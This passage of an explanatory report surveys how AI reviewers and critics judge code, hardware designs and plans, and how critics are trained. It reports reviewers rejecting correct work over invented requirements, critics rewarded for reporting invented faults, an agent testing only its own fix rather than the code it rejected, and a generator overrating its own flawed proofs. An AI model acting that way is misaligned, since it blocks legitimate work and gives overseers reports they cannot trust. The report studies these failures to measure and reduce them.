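Asking for an explanation and a fix barely changed how many bugs Farrag's reviewers caught. With corrected labels, they accepted 1.0% of buggy programs when asked only for a verdict and 0.8% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The benefit was that developers received an explanation and a fix along with a rejection. When the reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, their fixes passed the task's tests in 93.1% of reviews, or 85.1% on the two strongest test suites. Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug.

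Among 100 submissions, 10 of them buggy, the longer prompt would therefore produce about two extra false rejections and about nine working fixes. That is a good trade for a developer who reads the review, but a pipeline that uses only the verdict gets the extra false rejections and no benefit. Asking for a diagnosis only after a rejection might avoid the trade-off, but it would require a second call, and Farrag didn't test it.

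A proposed fix can also help test the objection behind it. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra generated inputs. If both pass and behave identically, or if the fix fails where the original passes, the filter overturns the rejection. It cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%.

In Farrag's replication, the filter reversed only 62 of 195 apparent false rejections, and many of the rejections it left in place were justified. In 64 cases, the fix and the original program gave different outputs on an input that the requirement allows. The requirement supported the fix in 57 of these, so the program labelled correct was at fault.

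Fixes to programs that really are correct are riskier. After the label corrections, 35 of 121 such fixes (28.9%) produced programs that failed their tests or didn't run.

### False rejection of hardware designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a hardware benchmark from the same month, found a similar imbalance with more carefully checked labels. It contains 114 matched pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each pair has one specification, one correct module and one buggy one, and simulation confirmed every label. In 97 pairs, the bug is a real mistake by a code-generating model. Twelve reviewers judged each module separately, without a simulator.

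| Reviewer | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |

Eleven of the twelve reviewer models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while false rejection rates for correct modules ranged from 2% to 59%. In total, the reviewers rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times. Older or smaller models had the highest false rejection rates, and the best reviewers made few errors of either kind.

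Even labels checked by simulation contained errors. Mahmud removed six more pairs in which the "buggy" module had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all the missed bugs. All 12 reviewers rejected one of the remaining "correct" modules, which conflicts with a table in its specification, so at least 12 of the 325 false rejections were justified.

Mahmud also compared real bugs with artificial ones, made by changing a single operator or value, on the same 42 designs. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but 9 of 504 artificial ones. Their false rejection rate barely changed. Most of the bugs in Farrag's experiment were also artificial, so reviewers would probably accept more than 0.8% of programs with bugs that models wrote by mistake.

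### Why reviewers object to correct work

Mahmud found three recurring causes of false rejection:

- **Misapplied language rules.** Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a correct multiplier because it thought that a shift would cut a value to four bits. Verilog's rules widen the calculation to eight bits in that context.
- **Invented requirements.** Reviewers demanded a particular delay, reset style or coding convention that the specification didn't mention.
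- **Objections to legal syntax.** Reviewers rejected valid constructs from SystemVerilog, the extended version of the language.

Invented requirements also appeared in Jin and Chen's data, where they accounted for 14.1% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting "correct" programs. Almost half (48.2%) were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an input that would show it. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of the explanations must have described real bugs, given what Farrag found in the same programs. Requiring a concrete failing input would help separate real bugs from imagined ones.

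A correct rejection can also rest on a false reason. Mahmud had two models classify the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections, with a third model to settle disagreements. The models classified 94% as identifying the real defect and 50 explanations as asserting a defect that didn't exist. A person checked those 50 and confirmed 48. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module that had the wrong kind of reset, but they cited valid syntax as the defect and didn't mention the reset.

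Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but named the defect in only 41%. A reviewer that rejects most modules will reject many buggy ones by chance, and a developer who follows its explanations may change the wrong line.

### Putting the reason before the verdict

Mahmud's standard format put the verdict first and the reason last. In 15 responses, a model gave a verdict, worked through the circuit and then reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for instance, accepted a module and then explained that the module computed the wrong logical function. Models write from beginning to end, so reasoning that follows a verdict can't change it. When Mahmud asked for the reason first, all 15 verdicts were correct.

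That change came with an instruction to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step. To separate their effects, Mahmud tested every combination of the two on the three models that had improved most: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Order | Short explanation | Step-by-step tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 73.5% | 72.2% |
| Reason first | 81.4% | 86.7% |

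Tracing helped only when the model did it before giving its verdict, though some of the drop in false rejections came from greater leniency. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 67 to 22 of the 114 correct modules, but its missed bugs rose from 2 to 10 of the 114 buggy ones. Gemma 4's false rejections fell from 44 to 18, while its missed bugs stayed at 4. Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little.

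This result may explain part of Jin and Chen's high rates, because their prompts also asked older models for the verdict first. But the best order seems to depend on the task and the model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models judge open-ended medical and scientific answers against a rubric, giving the verdict first, the critique first or no critique at all. Verdict-first judging was the most accurate in five of eight settings. It also made the judges more lenient than critique-first judging did, whereas in the Verilog experiment the verdict-first models were stricter.

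Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. They used two small models as judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, and took the correct answers from a vote of three larger models, which is weaker evidence than a simulation. For code and circuits, then, putting the reason first is the better default for a model that answers briefly, but a team should measure both kinds of error before adopting it.

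### Repeated reviews and test results

Asking the same reviewer again does little to remove false rejections. Mahmud asked each of three models five times and took the majority verdict, but accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. A majority vote removes random errors, and these models kept making the same mistakes. All five votes agreed on 93% to 94% of modules, and GPT-5.4 was wrong all five times on 28 of the 228 modules.

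Letting a reviewer run code helps only if it runs the code under review. Farrag had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 that the audited labels marked correct (18.2%). The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. This showed whether the fix worked, but not whether the original program had the fault the agent reported.

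Farrag also gave the six reviewers the results of running the examples printed in each requirement. This lowered false rejection by 1.5 points on the audited labels. With corrected labels, the estimated reduction was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A passing example rarely settles a dispute about an input it doesn't cover.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much reviewers depend on evidence that settles whether a defect is real. The study tested reviewers on real patches by coding agents, where the most common defect was a missing piece of work. On a small set of 32 patches, GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of the defects when it saw the patch alone, and it rejected almost no acceptable patches. It was then given an organised summary of the changes, the requirements and possible omissions, but nobody had checked whether those omissions were real.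 The summary made GPT-4.1 more likely to object to good and bad patches alike, so it caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches.

With results from the official tests, five of the six reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer acceptable patches than with the unchecked summary. Two of them correctly judged all 122 patches in a separate set. But those tests also defined which patches counted as correct, so the reviewers were close to having the answer. Guo and colleagues also tried a substitute that doesn't need the official tests. It looks for errors that the patch introduced and generates new tests, keeping only those that fail on the original code. With this evidence, the reviewer caught 76% of defective patches but still rejected 66% of acceptable ones.

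Some reviewers err towards acceptance. The Django reviewers in Shen and colleagues' experiment accepted about half or more of the wrong patches. Reviewers of written engineering requirements can also miss problems more often than they raise false alarms. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) compared ten OpenAI and Anthropic models with expert reviewers. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the problems the experts had identified and raised false alarms on 11% of the items the experts had found acceptable. The models almost always missed problems that called for engineering judgement, such as an unnecessary or incorrect requirement.

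### How many rejections are right

As with the Django patches, the share of rejections that are right depends on the base rate of bugs. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, and has the 5.9% false rejection rate and 0.8% false acceptance rate that Farrag measured for the explain-and-fix prompt with corrected labels.

- It rejects 10 × 0.992 = 9.9 buggy programs.
- It also rejects 90 × 0.059 = 5.3 correct ones.
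- Of the 15.2 rejections, 9.9 are right, or 65%.

In general, if b is the share of submissions that are buggy, r the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate, then

share of rejections that are right = b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + (1 − b)r]

When only one of the 100 programs is buggy, the same reviewer still rejects about 5.8 correct programs, so 15% of its rejections are right. The table compares this reviewer with one that has GPT-5.4's error rates on the hardware modules (28.9% false rejection and 3.5% false acceptance).

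| False rejection rate | Buggy submissions per 100 | Buggy ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 65% |
| 5.9% | 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 15% |
| 28.9% | 10 | 9.7 | 26.0 | 27% |
| 28.9% | 1 | 1.0 | 28.6 | 3% |

Catching more bugs would hardly improve these figures, because both reviewers already catch nearly all of them. Rejecting correct work less often helps much more. The verdict-only prompt rejects 3.7% of correct submissions and misses 1.0% of bugs. At those rates, 75% of rejections would be right if 10 in 100 submissions had a bug, and 21% if one in 100 did.

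A reviewer whose rejections are mostly wrong can still be useful as a filter. In the example with 10 buggy programs and 5.9% false rejection, about one accepted program in 1,000 would be buggy, compared with one in ten before the review. Someone has to spend time on the rejected work, but a specific explanation with a fix they can run should make each rejection quicker to check.

At the lower false rejection rate, a rejection is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than 5.6% of submissions are buggy. At the higher rate, that threshold rises to 23%. A team that knows roughly how often its generator fails can use these thresholds to decide whether a rejection should block a change or only prompt a closer look.

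## Checking a plan before it is carried out

A reviewer can test finished code by running it, but checking a plan means working out what would happen if someone carried it out. A program can do this exactly for plans written in a formal language, so researchers can compare a model's verdict on each plan with the right answer. Most measurements of plan critics use formal plans like these.

### What a valid plan requires

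A planning task has a starting state s₀, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change the state. Under the standard definition, used by Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, a plan a₁, a₂, …, a_T is valid if

- the preconditions of every action a_t hold in the state s_(t−1) that precedes it
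- each state s_t is what the effects of a_t produce from s_(t−1)
- the last state, s_T, satisfies the goal.

Researchers usually write such tasks in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) and check the plans with the validator VAL. If a plan is invalid, VAL identifies the first action whose preconditions fail (*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners*, 2026).

Blocksworld is a common test problem in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty, the block is on the table and nothing is on top of the block (the block is "clear"). It can stack a block on another only if the lower one is clear. Suppose that block C is on A, that A and B are on the table, and that the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A model proposes six steps:

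| Step | Action | Do the preconditions hold? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Yes | Hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | Put C on the table | Yes | C is on the table, hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up A | Yes | Hand holds A |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Yes | A is on B, B is no longer clear |
| 5 | Pick up B | No, because A is on top of B | Plan fails |
| 6 | Stack B on C | Not reached | |

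VAL would stop at step 5 and report that B isn't clear. A model could easily miss this because B was clear at the start, and the plan frees A and then includes steps for both parts of the goal. Only a checker that updates the state after step 4 would find the fault. To fix the plan, the hand should build from the bottom up after step 2, stacking B on C and then A on B.

### Propose, critique and revise

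A critic can send a faulty plan back to the generator, and many systems repeat this until the critic is satisfied:

1. Start with an empty record of past attempts.
2. Give the generator the task and the record, and have it write a plan.
3. Give the critic the task and the plan, and have it return a verdict with reasons.
4. If the critic accepts the plan, or the limit on rounds is reached, return the plan.
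5. Otherwise, add the plan and the critique to the record and go back to step 2.

If the critic accepts a faulty plan, the loop ends with that plan, and if it rejects a good one, the generator has to replace it with another that may be worse. VAL makes neither mistake under the formal rules, so a loop that uses it as the critic can't do worse than the generator's first attempt.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) includes a record of a model critiquing and revising its own plan for a problem with five blocks. The ninth action in the first plan was to pick up a block that had another on top of it. The critic caught this, but also objected that the block wasn't on the table, although it had earlier noted that step 4 put it there. The second plan failed because of another covered block. The third reached the goal after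 six actions and then tried to pick up a block that wasn't on the table. The critic rightly rejected that plan, but didn't point out that deleting the last two actions would have fixed it.

### GPT-4 as a critic of its own plans

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 both wrote and checked plans for 100 Blocksworld problems described in English, with up to 15 rounds per problem. A single attempt solved 40% of the problems, the self-critique loop solved 55%, and a loop with the plan validator VAL as the critic solved 88%. Of the final plans from the self-critique loop, 55 were valid and 45 were invalid. GPT-4 accepted 54 of the valid plans, but also 38 of the invalid ones.

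That 84% false acceptance rate covers only final plans. The loop ends as soon as GPT-4 accepts a plan, so the rate leaves out most of the invalid plans that GPT-4 correctly rejected earlier. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) later tested GPT-4 on 500 Blocksworld plans and found that it accepted 18.6% of the invalid plans and rejected 15.5% of the valid ones. The two results are compatible because even a moderate error rate can make a false acceptance likely over a long loop. If a critic accepts 18.6% of invalid plans and its errors are independent, it has about a 95% chance of accepting at least one of 15 invalid plans in a row.

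Stechly and colleagues also tested three other tasks. In the Game of 24, the model uses arithmetic to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but gives the actions and properties unrelated names. Each task had 100 problems, and the table shows the share solved.

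| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound verifier that names the first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts with a sound verifier | Majority vote of 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 4% |

Self-critique lowered the score on three of the tasks but raised it on Blocksworld. Scores fell on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld mainly because GPT-4 wrongly rejected 96% and 97% of correct solutions, respectively, so the loop discarded right answers until it ran out of rounds.

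The fresh attempts came from asking GPT-4 the same question repeatedly, without showing it earlier attempts or criticism, until the sound verifier accepted an answer. This kept most of the gain, and 25 attempts raised the Blocksworld score to 72%. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the benefit came largely from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback mattered little. Their Blocksworld results fit that conclusion less well, because the loop solved 60% when the feedback was only that the plan was wrong, compared with 87% when the feedback identified the first error.

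### A prompt that checks every action

Bohnet and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, reported much better results for self-critique. They tested models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. A single attempt solved 49.8% of the problems. Up to ten rounds of self-critique raised this to 85.5%, and taking a majority vote of five critiques in each round raised it to 89.3%. With VAL as the critic, the same loop reached 91.5%. On Logistics, a problem about delivering packages by truck and plane, self-critique raised the score from 60.7% to 93.2%. The self-critique runs used VAL only to score the final plans.

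Bohnet and colleagues gave their critic the formal rules and a fixed procedure for each action: copy out its preconditions, check whether they hold, then apply the action and write down the new state. This is roughly what VAL does. They then removed parts of this setup one after another to see which mattered, testing on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks.

| Critic's prompt | First plan correct | Final plan correct | Model calls per problem |
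|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Without the formal rules | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also without the three-part procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also without the instruction to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The last prompt still included instructions to evaluate the plan carefully and reason step by step, but the gain nearly disappeared. The critic also approved plans sooner with this prompt. The loop averaged 1.7 rounds per problem, at two calls per round, compared with about three rounds for the full version.

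### Why the results differ

The two groups disagree less about Blocksworld than their conclusions suggest, since self-critique raised GPT-4's score there too. Bohnet and colleagues didn't test the Game of 24 or graph colouring. The scores moved in opposite directions only on Mystery Blocksworld, where Gemini's rose from 22.3% to 37.8% with self-critique and voting, while GPT-4's fell from 4% to 0%. Even there, the two groups' problem sets weren't identical.

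The prompts, and not just the newer model, account for much of the difference in the size of the gain. When Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini the earlier group's critique templates, with the problems in English, self-critique raised its score only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With the problems in PDDL, the score rose from 40.3% to 47.3%. Adding step-by-step reasoning produced larger gains, from 20.3% to 29.7% in English and from 39.2% to 65.0% in PDDL. The main experiments also gave the generator 16 solved examples instead of one, so the critic had better plans to work with.

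A good prompt also wasn't enough for the small model Gemma 2 27B, which gained modestly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld. With the same kind of prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%.

Extra attempts may also explain part of the gain. Valmeekam and colleagues raised this possibility about their own result, in which GPT-4 went from 40% to 55%. More attempts don't help unless something identifies the good ones, as the majority vote in the earlier experiments shows. But even an imperfect verdict can do that without any useful criticism. If each fresh plan has a chance p of being correct, and the critic has a false rejection rate r and a false acceptance rate a, then with enough attempts

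share of accepted plans that are correct = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

With Gemini's 49.8% success rate and the error rates that Stechly and colleagues measured for GPT-4, the formula gives about 82%, close to Gemini's actual 85.5%. The formula overestimates success because it treats every problem as equally hard and every attempt as independent. For GPT-4, it gives 75%, but the actual result was only 55%. Still, it shows that retries and reasonably accurate verdicts could produce much of the improvement.

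Bohnet and colleagues show that a model can recognise valid plans well enough to be useful when it checks them action by action. How much the critic's written comments add is unknown. They didn't run the experiment that would settle this, which would use the same number of calls to generate fresh plans and keep the critic's verdicts but withhold its comments.

The original finding about GPT-4 is a poor guide to how well newer models can check a formal plan. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked models directly whether plans from PlanBench, a standard planning benchmark, were valid. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time and GPT-4o 80.4%. The reported figures imply that GPT-4o rejected about 32% of the valid plans and accepted only about 3% of the invalid ones.

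Adding a critic without such a procedure still helps older models little. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described planning tasks in English to four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and used a second call to the same model to review each action before it was carried out. With the critic, 66% of attempts at solvable tasks ended because the model chose an action with unmet preconditions, compared with 67% without it. The critic's rejections also used up calls, which were limited, so 15% of attempts ran out, compared with 0.6% without the critic.

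A checker may also need to recognise that no valid plan exists. Across all the prompts and agent designs in that study, the models recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts, and the version with the critic never did.

### Plans in ordinary language

A plan for a research project, a software migration or a holiday has no complete set of formal rules, so no program can validate it as a whole. A model can translate the plan into a formal language for a validator to check, but the translation may not mean the same thing as the original. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models' PDDL translations usually had valid syntax but captured the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time on one benchmark. GPT-5 did much better in the study by Ramani and colleagues, with 95.9% accuracy when it translated plans for a model checker, excluding the 6.9% of cases that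 gave no usable result. It was still more accurate when it judged the plans directly.

Cooking is a useful intermediate case, because many of its rules go unstated but researchers can write them into a simulator. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models plan 100 cooking tasks and ran the plans in a simulated kitchen. The simulator caught impossible actions, such as picking up an egg with a full hand. It also caught latent failures, in which every action works but the result is bad. For example, a robot might cut raw chicken and then use the same unwashed board for salad.

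Lu and colleagues tried two kinds of checking. In one, the model reviewed its finished draft against a checklist covering preconditions, food safety and missing steps, then revised it once. In the other, the model predicted the effects of each action before adding the action to the plan.

| Model | Plans with a failure, no check | Review of the finished draft | Check before each action |
|---|---|---|---|
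| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 65% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 73% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99% | 98% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 99% | 99% |

As in Blocksworld, the stronger models gained most, and checking action by action usually worked better than reviewing the whole plan. Tracking the state wasn't enough, however, because a critic also has to know which conditions matter, such as a dirty board. When GPT-5.4 tracked states without the safety checks, its impossible actions fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but its latent failures stayed at about 1.1. The safety checks alone cut latent failures to 0.55.

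Some of the benefit of a critique may come from the information in its checklist. When Lu and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 examples of latent failures before it planned, 32% of its plans were free of failures, compared with 13% originally and 35% after the checklist review. A team with a good checklist could give it to the generator first and then test whether a critic adds anything.

### Premortems and other plan critics

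The premortem prompt, which asks a model to imagine failure in advance, did little for forecasting. It might help more with ordinary plans, where many of the risks are unstated, but few published studies measure premortem or red-team prompts for such plans. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a critic that looks for likely causes of failure before an agent acts. The critic receives a list of planning errors from earlier runs, so it doesn't have to imagine the causes unaided.

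To build the critic's list of errors, Wang and colleagues ran an agent three times on each question in a set and had a model compare the successful and failed runs. After merging and editing the results, they kept three kinds of error: failing to check an answer against every condition in the task, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources too superficially. The critic checks each new plan for these errors and revises the plan if it finds one. If the agent gets stuck, it can make a new plan, which the critic also reviews.

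In one task, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed. After 14 fruitless steps, it planned to retrieve an archived image of the page. The critic objected that the agent's browsing tool couldn't fetch images and proposed reading the archived page's source text instead, which led to the answer. The objection was useful because it made a specific claim about a tool and offered an alternative.

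Wang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4.1 on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and other tools:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 46.1% |
| Critic and replanning, without the error list | 50.3% |
| Critic and error list, without replanning | 51.5% |
| Full system | 58.2% |

The full system solved 20 more tasks than the original agent and cost about 18% more to run. Without the error list, it solved only seven more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that a general request to anticipate problems helps less than a record of how similar plans have failed, though the experiment didn't include a premortem prompt.

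The critic reported a serious error in 74% of the plans it reviewed. The original agent failed only 54% of the tasks, so the critic probably objected to some plans that would have worked, though the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the first also counts plans made partway through a task. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the objections were correct.

Companies and developers already use plan critics, with even less public evidence. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) announced a critic for the company's coding agent, Jules. The critic reviews any plan that will run without a person's approval. Google reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates but doesn't explain how it measured this. If the figure is relative, a failure rate of 20% would fall to about 18%. The announcement doesn't say how often the critic wrongly objects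 to a plan.

PtcRunner, a software library, includes an adversarial plan critic that scores each plan. Its documentation shows a plan going back for revision if it scores below 8, but gives no measurements. The critic combines ordinary code, which finds structural faults such as circular dependencies, with a model that looks for problems such as assuming too readily that unreliable operations will succeed. The same division would suit other informal plans. For a trip, a program can check the budget and flight connections, and a model can assess whether the schedule is too tiring.

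False objections to such plans are hard to measure because once an agent has revised a plan, nobody learns whether the original would have worked. A team could estimate the rate of false objections by carrying out a random sample of the rejected plans unchanged and recording how many succeed, using a test environment if mistakes would be serious.

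## Training critics and verifiers to report real faults

Most of the reviewers described so far were general-purpose models following a prompt. A developer can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to review. The model writes many reviews, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward determines how readily the model objects. If every reported fault adds to the reward, the model gets more reward for reporting more faults, and unless something checks the reports, an invented fault adds as much as a real one.

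Checking the reports doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small models to judge short Python functions, half of them buggy. A model could answer "correct", which earned a fixed reward whether or not the function had a bug, or "buggy", along with an input that should make the function fail. The second answer earned a reward only if the input exposed a bug, so a model could never earn one by reporting a bug in a correct function.

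On a buggy program, reporting the bug earns more on average than approving the program when

chance that the input exposes the bug × payment for a confirmed bug > payment for "correct"

Before this training, one model's inputs worked 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for answering "correct". At 1.29 times, the model ended up reporting at most 3% of the bugs. At about four times, it reported 93% of the bugs, but the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% before training to 45%. The other model's share fell from 74% to 52%. At about 2.7 times, neither model lost much accuracy on correct programs.

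The false rejections occurred because an update that makes "buggy" more likely on buggy programs also makes it more likely on correct ones. If the reward is high enough, this effect outweighs what the model learns from the correct programs. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on buggy programs alone, within 30 steps it no longer called any correct program correct. They ran each of these settings only once per model, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other critics, but the mechanism is a reason to include plenty of correct work in a critic's training data.

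### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT dates from 2024 and is well behind current reviewers, but its training is a useful example because people supplied the reward. People can reward a critic for real faults only if they can recognise them, which is hard when a critique makes obscure claims about unfamiliar code. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors insert the faults themselves:

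1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in review. They also check that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this.
2. The contractor ranks three model-written critiques along with their own description. They rate whether each critique catches the inserted bug, misses other serious problems, invents a problem or makes trivial complaints.
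3. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
5. When someone uses the critic, a search generates 28 candidate critiques and selects one.

Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but their rankings agreed much more when they had a description of an inserted bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse in automated tests, even on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself.

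The search in the last step controls how many faults the critic reports. Each comment in a critique follows a quoted passage, or highlight, from the code. The search forces the critic to begin a highlight, samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It does this four times, then chooses the candidate with the highest value of

rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights

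Here rm_score is the reward model's score, num_highlights is the number of highlights, and LENGTH_MODIFIER is the bonus per highlight. Suppose a critique with two highlights scores 1.0 and one with five scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1, their totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search picks the critique with two highlights. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the one with five.

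A longer critique is more likely to include a bug that a shorter one missed, but also more likely to include an invented one. Raising the bonus for longer critiques therefore reduces missed bugs but increases false complaints, and a user can change the bonus without retraining the critic. The settings that McAleese and colleagues tested produced an average of two to five highlights per critique. They didn't know which setting would be best for producing ChatGPT's training data, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting.

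CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer, and raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had made and a person had already caught, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' only 62.8% of the time. On these bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ordinary ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time, which OpenAI attributes partly to CriticGPT making fewer trivial complaints and inventing fewer problems.

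The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the natural ones, which helps explain the difference. As a side effect of the training, CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Without the search, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs, although a larger share of the problems it reported were real.

### People working with CriticGPT

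CriticGPT still invented problems more often than people did, so McAleese and colleagues tested whether contractors could remove them by editing its critiques. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The edited critiques were more thorough than critiques people wrote alone, and had fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's own. Raters preferred the edited critiques to those of unaided people 60.4% of the time, about the same rate as for CriticGPT's unedited critiques.

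The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, people reread the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that there was a serious problem. When a second contractor checked "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got similarly low ratings. CriticGPT was evidently good at picking out answers to recheck, though about three in four of its critiques didn't substantially lower the rating.

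Critiques did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard programming-competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a solution that passed the tests and one that failed, with one critique of each and no way to run the code. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a passing solution, and McAleese and colleagues suspect a single critique was too little effort to find the bug in a failing one.

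### Making realistic bugs

Inserted bugs are useful for training only if they resemble the bugs a critic will have to find. In the Verilog experiment described earlier, reviewers missed real bugs more often than artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is a single visible change, while a model's own mistake is part of code the model generated to look right. CriticGPT's contractors avoided this weakness by testing their bugs against a critic, but paying people to do this is slow and expensive.

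Newer methods use models to create the bugs. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, asked coding agents to add features to existing programs and kept the bugs the agents introduced by accident. Training on 1,200 of these bugs gave results 2% better than training on 3,000 from other collections. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) rewards a model for inserting valid bugs that are hard to fix, much as McAleese and colleagues had proposed. Both projects trained models to repair code, so they don't show how much this training would help a critic.

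### Rewarding the reason as well as the verdict

A critic can also learn from expert verdicts, without anyone ranking its critiques. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for mathematical proofs this way. Experts gave each proof a score s of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The verifier wrote an analysis of the proof's faults and gave its own score, s′. At first its reward was

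R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward does not depend on whether the faults are real. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. A verifier earns the full reward for giving the proof 0, even if it overlooks this step and objects to a sound one instead. Training then makes the invented objection more likely, along with the correct score.

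Shao and colleagues closed the gap with meta-verification. Experts graded the verifier's analyses on whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to give the same grades. Its grade then became part of the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the terms multiply, a correct score supported by a worthless analysis (R_meta = 0) now earns nothing.

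The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also supplied the training reward, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades too generously. Expert grades of analyses from before and after training would be stronger evidence.

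### Using the verifier to train a proof writer

The trained verifier next supplied the reward for a generator that writes proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded both parts:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

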